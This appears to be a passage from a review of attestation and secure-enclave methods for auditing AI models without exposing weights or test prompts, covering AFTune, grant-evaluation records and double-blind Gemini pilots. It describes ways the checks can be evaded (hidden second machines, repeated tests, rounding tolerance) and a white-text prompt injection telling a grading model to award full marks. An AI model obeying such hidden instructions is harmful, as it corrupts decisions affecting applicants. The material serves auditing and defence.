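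*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that exposes signals from the model's internal computations without revealing the weights, so that evaluators can look for suppressed abilities and for dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove. A controlled exit limits how much information can leave the enclave. This limit would matter much more than in an ordinary benchmark, because internal signals can reveal far more about the weights than a score does.

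An attestable audit also covers only the model that the company submits. Gloria Z points out that an operator can start a second virtual machine with a different model, and the first machine's attestation will not reveal it. This matters to a regulator that wants to know about every model a company runs, and especially to governments trying to verify a treaty, but it doesn't threaten a hospital that checks the statement attached to every answer. Gloria Z roughly estimates that 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in one proposed treaty.

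### Designs that followed

Imamura generalises the idea from AI benchmarks to any secret software. A developer runs a public checking program on secret source code inside an enclave. The hardware signs the hash of the code together with the check's settings and verdict. The earlier paper's listing leaves out the verdict. A second enclave program compiles the code and signs a link between the source and the compiled program. A customer can then confirm that the running program came from code that passed the check, without seeing the code.

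The same method works for a language model, with the weights in place of the source code and a benchmark score as the result. Imamura describes this case but did not build it. The demonstration checks a Python script for syntax errors and common security flaws inside Intel SGX, which is far simpler than testing a large model on a GPU.

In this design the developer runs the check and chooses which certificates to show, so it can hide failures. Suppose a regulator accepts a model if at most 8 of its 500 answers are toxic, and the developer's model averages 12. The model would pass a single test about 15 per cent of the time. If the developer could run ten independent tests and publish the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 80 per cent. Imamura recommends that customers specify in advance which checks they require. This stops the developer from choosing an easy test, but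 it could still repeat the required test until the model passes. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues handles this better because the auditor takes part in every run and can count them.

If someone finds a serious flaw in the enclave's firmware, the vendor revokes the affected version, and certificates issued under it no longer pass verification. The company then has to repeat the audit on repaired hardware, and it needs the auditor's help again if the audit questions are secret.

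*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to individual decisions instead of benchmark scores. In the paper's scenario, a public agency uses a language model to help assess funding applications and keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. For each application, the enclave signs a record containing hashes of the original document, the cleaned-up text and the model's full input, along with the measurement of the model and rules, the time and the output. An appeals body can use this record to confirm that the agency used the declared model and did not change the score afterwards.

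The inputs here come from people with a reason to manipulate the model, unlike an auditor's questions. An applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to award full marks. The agency's software removes hidden content and records anything suspicious before the text reaches the enclave. Because this cleaning happens outside the enclave, an appeals body has to repeat it to be sure that the agency removed nothing else. The agency may also maintain the public list of approved models and rules, which Bicakci recognises as a conflict of interest. The paper presents a design without measurements. Bicakci also notes that a signature proves which model and rules produced a score, not that the score was fair.

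AFTune, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe, deals with models that don't fit in an enclave. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and the enclave checks samples of the work afterwards:

1. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks. During each run it saves the data that pass from one block to the next, and it sends the client hashes of the data.
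2. Once it has the hashes, the client chooses some blocks at random.
3. An enclave on the provider's side loads the weights and input of each chosen block, compares them with the hashes, and repeats the calculation.
4. The client learns whether the results match, but never sees the weights.

AFTune's recording slowed inference by 4 to 15 per cent for two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and checking one block took 6 to 27 seconds. AFTune can also check fine-tuning, which took 11 to 36 per cent longer with recording switched on. This would be a useful addition because an audit of the finished model doesn't reveal how the company trained it.

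As in Ge and colleagues' checks on training, sampling catches large changes much more reliably than small ones. If a cheating provider alters k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance of detection is roughly 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ. For example, if the provider replaces all of Llama-3.1-8B during a single period of training, checking 20 per cent of the blocks detects this 87 per cent of the time. If the provider changes only a tenth of the weights, checking half of the blocks detects it half of the time.

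This check also has to tolerate rounding differences between the enclave's processor and the GPU. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, an attacker could hide a harmful change to the model's answer within that tolerance. They therefore treat 32-bit arithmetic as the minimum for checking inference. Their experiments used bfloat16 unless they state otherwise, so the reported slowdown probably excludes the extra time 32-bit arithmetic would take.

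AFTune hides the weights from the client but reveals every input to the provider, so it can't replace an attestable audit whose questions must stay secret. It would suit the period after the audit, when the company wants to serve the approved model on ordinary GPUs and the hospital wants to check occasionally that the company is still serving that model. The hospital would have to let the company see its records.

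### Audits of a real proprietary model

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues had no real secrets to protect, because Llama's weights and the benchmarks they used are public. The same was true of a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own and ran in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100, and that the institute supplied a set of biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the model was GPT-2 and that the questions were also public.

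An audit with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and that Google had not seen their prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either. In one evaluation, AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Each side used OpenMined's PySyft software to submit its secret material and approve what would run.

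*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the MLCommons test, which used prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran on Google's cloud, in a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and one H100 in confidential mode. Google loaded the uncompressed weights into it, so the real model could be tested without needing a smaller substitute. Google's model server also ran inside the enclave and communicated with other programs through channels within the machine instead of over a network.

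The pilots show that a large AI company will put a commercial model into such an enclave and let outsiders test it. But Flash-Lite is a small member of its family and ran on a single GPU, so the pilots don't establish that the method works for the largest models. The announcements by Google and OpenMined describe only the test and don't mention any equivalent of the protocol's last stage, in which users receive proof that their answers come from the model the auditor tested.

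Google's cloud was an awkward place for the test because Google owned the model, had an interest in its score and controlled the building where the machine stood. Google did not have quite the double role that Amazon has with Nitro, since the attestation ultimately relies on Intel's and NVIDIA's keys. Citing the TEE.fail attack, Imamura advises against hosting an audit with anyone who has both physical access and a reason to cheat, and recommends a neutral third party. Cloud companies are natural candidates, except when the model is their own. Nothing suggests that Google interfered with the pilots. But if a test decided whether a model could go on sale, the evaluators would have good reason to ask for another company's cloud, and Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights.
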